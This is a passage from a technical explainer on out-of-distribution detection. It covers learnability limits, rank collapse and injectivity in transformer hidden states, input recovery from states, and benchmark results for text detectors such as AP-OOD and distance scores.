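Flagging larger values would fail badly if the OOD values had a mean of −2. If half of all inputs are OOD, the best rule for a mean of 2 is to flag values above 1, and the best rule for a mean of −2 is to flag values below −1. Each rule misclassifies 15.9% of inputs in its own case. The ID data are identical in both cases, so no amount of ID data is enough to choose between the rules. The best rule that treats the two cases alike flags values above 1.34 or below −1.34 and misclassifies 21.7% of inputs in either case.

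The best detector can be learned from ID data alone only if, for each possible ID distribution, a single rule is close to the best one for every OOD distribution that might occur with it. If the range of possible OOD distributions is too wide, no such rule exists.

Fang and colleagues asked in 2022 whether OOD detection is learnable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) develops the theory for both error rates and AUROC. It concludes that there may be no algorithm that works in every setting, but identifies settings in which learning is possible.

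Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic. Uniform learnability requires one sample size to be enough for every problem in a class, while non-uniform learnability lets the required size depend on the problem. They show that several negative results become positive when only non-uniform learnability is required.

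For example, suppose OOD inputs fall into gaps of unknown width between ID inputs. A nearest-neighbour detector needs more data to resolve narrower gaps, so no fixed number of training examples is enough for all widths, though each width has some number that is enough. The weaker requirement doesn't help with the two Gaussian cases above, where the ID data remain the same however many examples one collects.

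### Would some OOD examples help?

In practice, a detector needs to work only on the shifts that occur, and someone who can collect examples of those shifts can fit the detector to them. In the example with 101 features, ten labelled images of each kind would be enough to find the useful feature. The difference between the averages for the two kinds of image would be about 3 for that feature, while for the others it would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.45.

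This works if later OOD images differ from ID images in the same way. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested what happens when they don't. They fitted scores to labelled ID and OOD features from 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. In one version, the fitting data included half of the OOD set used for the test. In the other, the OOD images used for fitting came only from the benchmark's other OOD sets.

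| Score | ImageNet, same OOD set | ImageNet, new OOD set | CIFAR-100, same OOD set | CIFAR-100, new OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based, no OOD data | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| 13 summary measures, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| All features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

The linear classifier that used all the features was excellent on the OOD sets it was trained on, so the features contained the necessary information. On new OOD sets, it lost most of its advantage for ImageNet, and for CIFAR-100 it did worse than a score fitted without any OOD data. It had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Tuning a single constant on the benchmark's validation set didn't cause this problem, but it hardly improved the results.

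Lee and Kang explain the loss with a formula for linear classifiers. Let Δ be the shift from the ID average to the average of the new OOD set, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the OOD sets used for fitting, with lengths and angles measured relative to the features' spread. The loss in separation is then

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

where a separation of d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973.

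In the example with 101 features, the separation is 3. If a second OOD source differs only in the second feature, its shift is at right angles to the first, and a classifier trained on the first source does no better than chance. If the angle is 60°, half the separation remains and the AUROC is 85.6, still much better than the Mahalanobis score's 67. Training on OOD examples can therefore help detect new sources, but only if their shifts are similar enough in direction.

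Using OOD examples to train the network itself has similar limits. The "wrong questions" paper tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of OOD images. Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection on most OOD sets, but not on MNIST. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed. The researchers also trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third "OOD" class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as OOD but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

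The ID labels may also help find useful directions, without any OOD images. CORE, a detector by Yang, Kim and Bahk, removes the part of the features that lies along the direction determining a class's score, then uses the typical direction of what remains for that class. Its average AUROC over five combinations of network and dataset was 84.9, the highest of the detectors they compared, and it came first in three of the five. This suggests that ID data can help even if they don't identify the best directions for a particular OOD set.

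Broader pretraining can teach a network distinctions that the ID labels don't require. According to the "wrong questions" paper, this helps but doesn't close the gap. In its tests of 12 networks, even the best of six detectors performed worse than the labelled classifier on ImageNet-OOD. Selecting directions with the help of OOD images made up much of the difference. Some networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k detected ImageNet-OOD images much better than other networks with nearly the same accuracy. But those images come from ImageNet-21k, so these networks, like those tested on SSB-hard, had already learned the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

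## Whether language models keep different texts apart

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector called a hidden state for each token at every layer. A text of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states at the last layer, so a detector that needs one feature vector has to pick one or combine them. In decoder models, which generate text token by token, the detector usually uses the last token's state, because only that state depends on the whole text. In encoder models, where every token's state depends on the whole text, it usually uses the average of the states or the state of a special first token.

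Most language models are transformers, like the vision transformers that did well on unfamiliar images. Transformers use attention, which averages over tokens, and averaging tends to make representations more alike.

### How attention pulls tokens together

For each token, attention computes a positive weight for every token it can attend to, and these weights sum to 1. The token's new vector is the weighted average of those tokens' vectors, multiplied by a learned value matrix.

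In a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the first two tokens have vectors x₁ and x₂, and the value matrix is left out, the first token keeps x₁ because it attends only to itself. If the second token gives equal weight to both, its new vector is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which halves the difference between the two tokens' vectors. After ten such layers, 1/1,024 of the original difference is left.

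Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that networks made only of attention layers can collapse much faster than this. Let X be the matrix with one row per token, and let res(X) be what remains after subtracting the best common vector from every row. After L layers with H attention heads each (heads are attention computations that run in parallel),

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X_L)\rVert\le\left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt d}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}\lVert \mathrm{res}(X_0)\rVert^{3^L}$$

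where β limits the size of the weights and d is the number of values each head uses to compare tokens. If the first factor is 1 and the tokens start with a difference of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The collapse speeds up because similar tokens also get similar attention weights, so they end up with nearly the same average. A matrix with identical rows has rank one, hence the name rank collapse.

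The bound is useful only if the tokens start close together. With an initial difference of 2, the bound grows to 8 and then 512. But Dong and colleagues observed collapse in a much wider range of cases than the theorem covers.

Rank collapse makes the tokens within one text alike, but OOD detection compares different texts. The vector that a text's tokens share could still differ from one text to the next. In the decoder example, however, the second token approaches x₁ whatever x₂ was, so the last state loses everything except the first token. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that this happens in the limit of infinitely many layers, under certain assumptions about normalisation and the attention weights. Many models start every text with the same marker, so in that limit they would give all texts the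 same features.

### What counteracts the averaging

Real transformers add a residual connection around each attention layer. In the two-token example, the first vector becomes 2x₁ and the second becomes 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₁. The difference between them grows by a factor of 1.5 while the first vector doubles, so the difference relative to the first vector is multiplied by 0.75 per layer. If the value matrix multiplies each vector by −0.5, this relative difference grows by a factor of 1.5 instead. Residual connections therefore allow a transformer to avoid collapse, but whether it does depends on the weights.

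The proof by Dong and colleagues is consistent with this. It shows that infinitely many weight settings preserve the differences between tokens. Setting the value matrices to zero, for example, does so by switching attention off. The proof doesn't show that trained weights are among these settings. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a later preprint that gives conditions under which residual connections alone don't preserve the differences and large weights are needed too.

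*Force without transmission* (2026) provides some direct evidence from training. Small language models of 9 to 11 million parameters collapsed in rank when the experimenters weakened the residual connection, but not when they left it intact and increased weight decay or the initial weights. Adding a loss term that penalised the collapse didn't reverse it, because almost none of the term's gradient reached the attention weights that mattered. Restoring the residual connection brought the rank back, but the models' loss did not return to that of a healthy network.

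Each transformer block also contains a feed-forward network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which processes every token separately. It can enlarge a small difference between two tokens, which slows the collapse, but it gives identical outputs for identical inputs.

Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size, using only that token's own values. Dong and colleagues argued that it plays no role, because multiplying by a matrix can't raise the rank. But their formula instead rescales each feature across the tokens, and their argument doesn't establish whether the differences between tokens shrink to nothing. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, found that tokens still merge exponentially fast when the value matrices only rotate vectors, but that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank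 from one to full with other value matrices.

Wu and colleagues also extended the collapse theorem to decoders, where tokens can't read later ones. Without layer normalisation or residual connections, the differences after t layers are at most proportional to

$$(1-\epsilon^{r})^{t/r}$$

where ε is the smallest attention weight and r is the number of steps needed for information to reach every token from the best-placed one. In an ordinary decoder r is 1, because every token can read the first. Local attention, which limits each token to its neighbours, makes r larger and the collapse slower. For long texts the bound allows very slow collapse anyway. With 1,000 tokens, ε can be no more than 0.001, and after 32 layers the bound has fallen by only 3%.

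### Why two texts almost never share a state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a decoder almost surely gives different texts different last-token states. If we draw the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution and train for any finite number of gradient steps, then with probability 1 no two texts within the model's maximum length share a last-token state.

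For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, and its last-token state is θ² for text A and θ + 2 for text B. The two states are equal only when θ is 2 or −1, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being either value.

A transformer's states are real-analytic functions of its weights, which means they are smooth in a particularly strong sense. The squared distance between the states of two texts is therefore also real-analytic, and such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two texts, for example by making an attention head read the first token at which they differ. The number of texts is finite, so the zero-volume sets for all pairs of texts together still have zero volume. They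 also show that a gradient step can't map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so training doesn't make the states of two texts exactly equal either.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, step sizes below 1 and exact real numbers. It also excludes hand-made exceptions, such as two tokens with the same embedding (the vector a token starts with). The result doesn't contradict the theorem by Smith and colleagues that a map to fewer dimensions must merge some inputs, because that theorem is about continuous inputs. Texts up to a given length form a finite set, and a map can send finitely many points to different places even on a line.

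To test the result, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. They then took the ten texts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared 343 billion pairs per model. Again, they found no identical states.

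Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured a similar increase with depth in Llama and Qwen models and found that it mostly came from longer vectors. The distances between the closest texts, divided by the average vector length, stayed roughly constant across layers, so the increase doesn't mean that later layers separate texts better.

### Different, but arbitrarily close

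The theorem rules out only a distance of exactly zero. In the one-weight model, θ = 2.000001 gives states of 4.000004 for A and 4.000001 for B. These differ by only 0.000003, and a θ closer to 2 would make the difference smaller. Training can even push θ toward 2. If each step halves the distance between θ and 2, fifty steps reduce an initial distance of 1 to about 10⁻¹⁵, but the distance never reaches zero in a finite number of steps.

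A model can therefore be injective and still have feature collapse. Suppose each text has a single feature and the training texts lie at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. New ID texts fall about 0.03 from the nearest training text, while OOD texts fall only 0.0001 away, at 0.1001, 0.2001 and so on. Every text has its own value, so someone with a complete list of texts and values could identify any text from its value. But a nearest-neighbour detector would rate every OOD text as more familiar than every new ID text, giving an AUROC of 0.

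Limited numerical precision can round two slightly different internal states to the same value. Barbero and colleagues proved that if two texts are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, their final states become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer, provided that information about position fades with distance. For example, an attention head that averages evenly over a 0 followed by 49 ones gives 0.98, and with 50 ones it gives about 0.9804. Numbers in this range are about 0.0039 apart in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, so bfloat16 stores both averages as 0.98046875.

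In Gemma 7B, a decoder from Google, the difference between the internal states for two texts of repeated digits was close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. Varying the digits delayed this effect, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Ordinary writing rarely repeats itself like this, which explains why the large collision tests found no collisions.

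Some different texts must produce the same 16-bit state, because there are more possible texts than states. The last state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the possible texts outnumber these states once texts are longer than about 3,900 tokens. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, but collisions also occur in real text when the states are rounded more coarsely. Von Strauss rounded the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits and found 1,713 identical pairs, but found none at 8 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights to 4 bits instead of the states, which could therefore still take many more values.

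Von Strauss also estimated a lower Lipschitz constant for text, the smallest change in the state per changed token, and found that it shrinks as texts get longer. This is weaker evidence of collapse than it seems, because the estimate uses random pairs of texts, which differ at nearly every position. The ratio is therefore roughly the distance between the states divided by the text length, and it would fall as texts get longer even if the distances stayed the same.

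Sentences that differ in one token are a harder test. *TIDE* (2026) compared such sentences in a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters and found that their states stayed close together until the last few layers. When the differing token was a number, the states were close in those layers too.

### Recovering the text from hidden states

If the states identify the text, it should be possible to recover the text from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this one token at a time, using the states at all positions. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so they try candidate tokens until one reproduces that state, then keep that token and move on to the second position. On GPT-2 Small, this method recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

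Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied where such a search goes wrong. For each position, they first looked for any vector, not necessarily a real token, that reproduces the last-layer state of GPT-2, then tested the tokens nearest to that vector. Testing up to 2,000 tokens per position recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and testing up to 10,000 with a longer search recovered 97.5%. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings are crowded together, while content words were recovered almost perfectly.

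Even the last layer of GPT-2 retains nearly all the words of a short text. But each step of the recovery only has to identify one token, with all the earlier ones already known. A detector that uses only the last state doesn't have that advantage, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state alone to future work. The search also needs the model's weights and many runs of the model, whereas a detector measures a distance once. Being able to recover a text's words is therefore little evidence of whether unusual texts lie far from ordinary ones.

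### Fine-tuning helps with new topics and hurts with new domains

Early work on OOD detection in text mostly used encoders fine-tuned to classify. In 2020, Liu and colleagues applied SNGP to one such encoder, BERT, and it detected questions outside a dialogue system's scope better than ordinary BERT. However, the distance guarantee doesn't hold for transformers. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, note that standard attention has no overall Lipschitz constant. Attention scores depend on products of token vectors, so doubling the vectors quadruples the scores, and limiting the weight matrices isn't enough to bound how much attention stretches distances. Furuya and colleagues design a form of attention that never increases distances between token vectors for a given context, but this upper bound doesn't prevent collapse.

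Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested whether fine-tuning is useful for detection at all. They took RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, and compared its pretrained features with those after fine-tuning on the ID labels. The AUROC values were:

| ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours, pretrained | Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned |
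|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | RTE (sentence pairs) | 100.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 99.0 | 96.1 | 98.8 | 95.1 |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 99.6 | 89.3 | 96.7 | 86.5 |
| News, some categories | News, other categories | 55.0 | 87.7 | 81.6 | 92.5 |

Fine-tuning made detection worse when the OOD texts came from another domain and much better when they were new categories of the same kind of news. Yang, Kar and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned DINOv2 on images. Uppaal and colleagues' explanation is that the pretrained model puts each domain in its own cluster, while fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into one per class and texts from other domains land in the gaps. Detection of those texts got steadily worse as fine-tuning went on, so Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early as a compromise.

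The result in the last row also depends heavily on the detector. On the same pretrained features, the Mahalanobis score was barely better than chance while nearest neighbours reached 81.6, so the pretrained model had not merged the news categories. The near-perfect scores in the first two rows may partly reflect easy tests, because newsgroup posts differ from sentence pairs and film reviews in length and layout as well as topic.

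### What an average over tokens hides

Averaging the hidden states of a text can remove a difference between ID and OOD texts that is still present in the individual states. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Each ID text has one state near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The average is close to (0, 0) for both, so no detector that uses only the average can tell them apart.

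Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. Each has a learned vector w, and tokens whose states point in the direction of w count for more:

$$\bar z=\sum_s a_s z_s,\qquad a_s=\frac{e^{\beta\,w^\top z_s}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta\,w^\top z_{s'}}}$$

Here z_s is the state of token s, and β controls how selective the weights are. With β = 0, all tokens count equally, and with enough vectors w the method reduces to the Mahalanobis score. Training needs only ID texts.

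They tested it on PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model, after fine-tuning on XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with summaries. The AUROC values for the encoder's states were:

| OOD data | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 69.0 | 54.3 | 97.5 |
| Newsroom (38 news publications) | 86.4 | 73.8 | 98.5 |
| Reddit posts | 98.6 | 94.5 | 99.9 |
| Samsum (casual dialogues) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.8 |

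The improvement was largest on articles from another news outlet, the nearest OOD set. The encoder stayed the same, so its states already separated the outlets. This difference could be found without any OOD examples, unlike most of the hidden differences in image features.

On English-to-French translation, the gain was much smaller. Averaged over eight OOD sets, the AUROC for the encoder's states rose from 71.0 with the Mahalanobis score to 74.8 with AP-OOD. On one of these sets, the news collection newstest2014, the Mahalanobis score was at chance (49.1) and AP-OOD reached only 56.4.

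### Distances that rank texts backwards

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested decoder models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B. It compared a classifier trained on labelled examples with a distance score fitted only to in-distribution texts, using the same features for both. The features were nine numbers per text that summarise how the model's hidden states change from layer to layer, such as how much their direction turns, so they contain far less information than the hidden states themselves.

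Length turned out to matter a great deal. On spam messages, a score adapted from earlier work had an AUROC of 91.9. When Saghir compared only spam and normal messages of similar length, it fell to 53.0. The score had mostly measured length. With lengths matched, the nine features gave these results on held-out texts:

| ID data | OOD data | Labelled classifier | Distance from ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
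| Non-toxic chat messages | Toxic chat messages | 65.6 | 45.7 |
| Ordinary tweets | Hateful tweets | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Non-ironic tweets | Ironic tweets | 61.4 | 43.5 |

The labelled classifier detected a modest difference between the ID and OOD texts, but the distance tended to rank the OOD texts as more familiar than the ID ones. The OOD texts' centre was further from the ID centre, but they were less spread out. Suppose each of the nine features has a standard deviation of 1 for ID texts, so that their squared distance from the ID centre averages 9. If the OOD centre is 1 away and each feature has a standard deviation of 0.8 for OOD texts, their average is 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76. The same effect gives images of house numbers a high density under a model of CIFAR-10.

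Correcting for the difference in spread doesn't reliably improve detection. When Saghir artificially gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC rose from 44.4 to 54.5 for hateful tweets but fell from 74.2 to 63.6 for spam, which is more spread out than normal messages. None of ten further tests clearly showed the reversal, as five were above chance and five were inconclusive.

Four other models, with up to 4 billion parameters, showed nearly the same pattern. The full hidden states of the much larger models now in wide use may separate such texts better than nine summary numbers from a small model.

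### What is unfamiliar to a model that has read nearly everything?

A large language model is trained on books, code, chat logs and much of the web, so hardly any ordinary text comes from a source outside its training data. Hofmann and colleagues also note that developers often keep the training data secret, and that training has several phases with different data, so it isn't clear which phase's data should count as ID.

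Most studies therefore define ID data by the task. Uppaal and colleagues count the task's dataset as ID, regardless of the model's pretraining data. Saghir calls a text OOD if it differs from a chosen set of reference texts for the system in use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for harmful prompts, treats its own training prompts as ID and flags new ones by their Mahalanobis distance. By these definitions, a sonnet is OOD for a bank's customer-service assistant even if the model was trained on thousands of sonnets. It would be ID for a poetry tutor built on the same model, although its features would be the same.

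Hofmann and colleagues formally define a text as OOD if its probability under the ID distribution is below a threshold. However, each additional token lowers a text's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and one of 20 tokens has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A fixed threshold would therefore classify long texts as OOD, however ordinary they are.

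Saghir's toxic and non-toxic messages come from the same chat collection, so they differ in category but not in source. Toxic messages are typical of that collection, so a low AUROC for separating them from non-toxic ones is weak evidence about how the model would handle text it had never seen. Testing this would require a model with public training data, such as Pythia-160M, a small decoder on which Hofmann and colleagues also ran AP-OOD.
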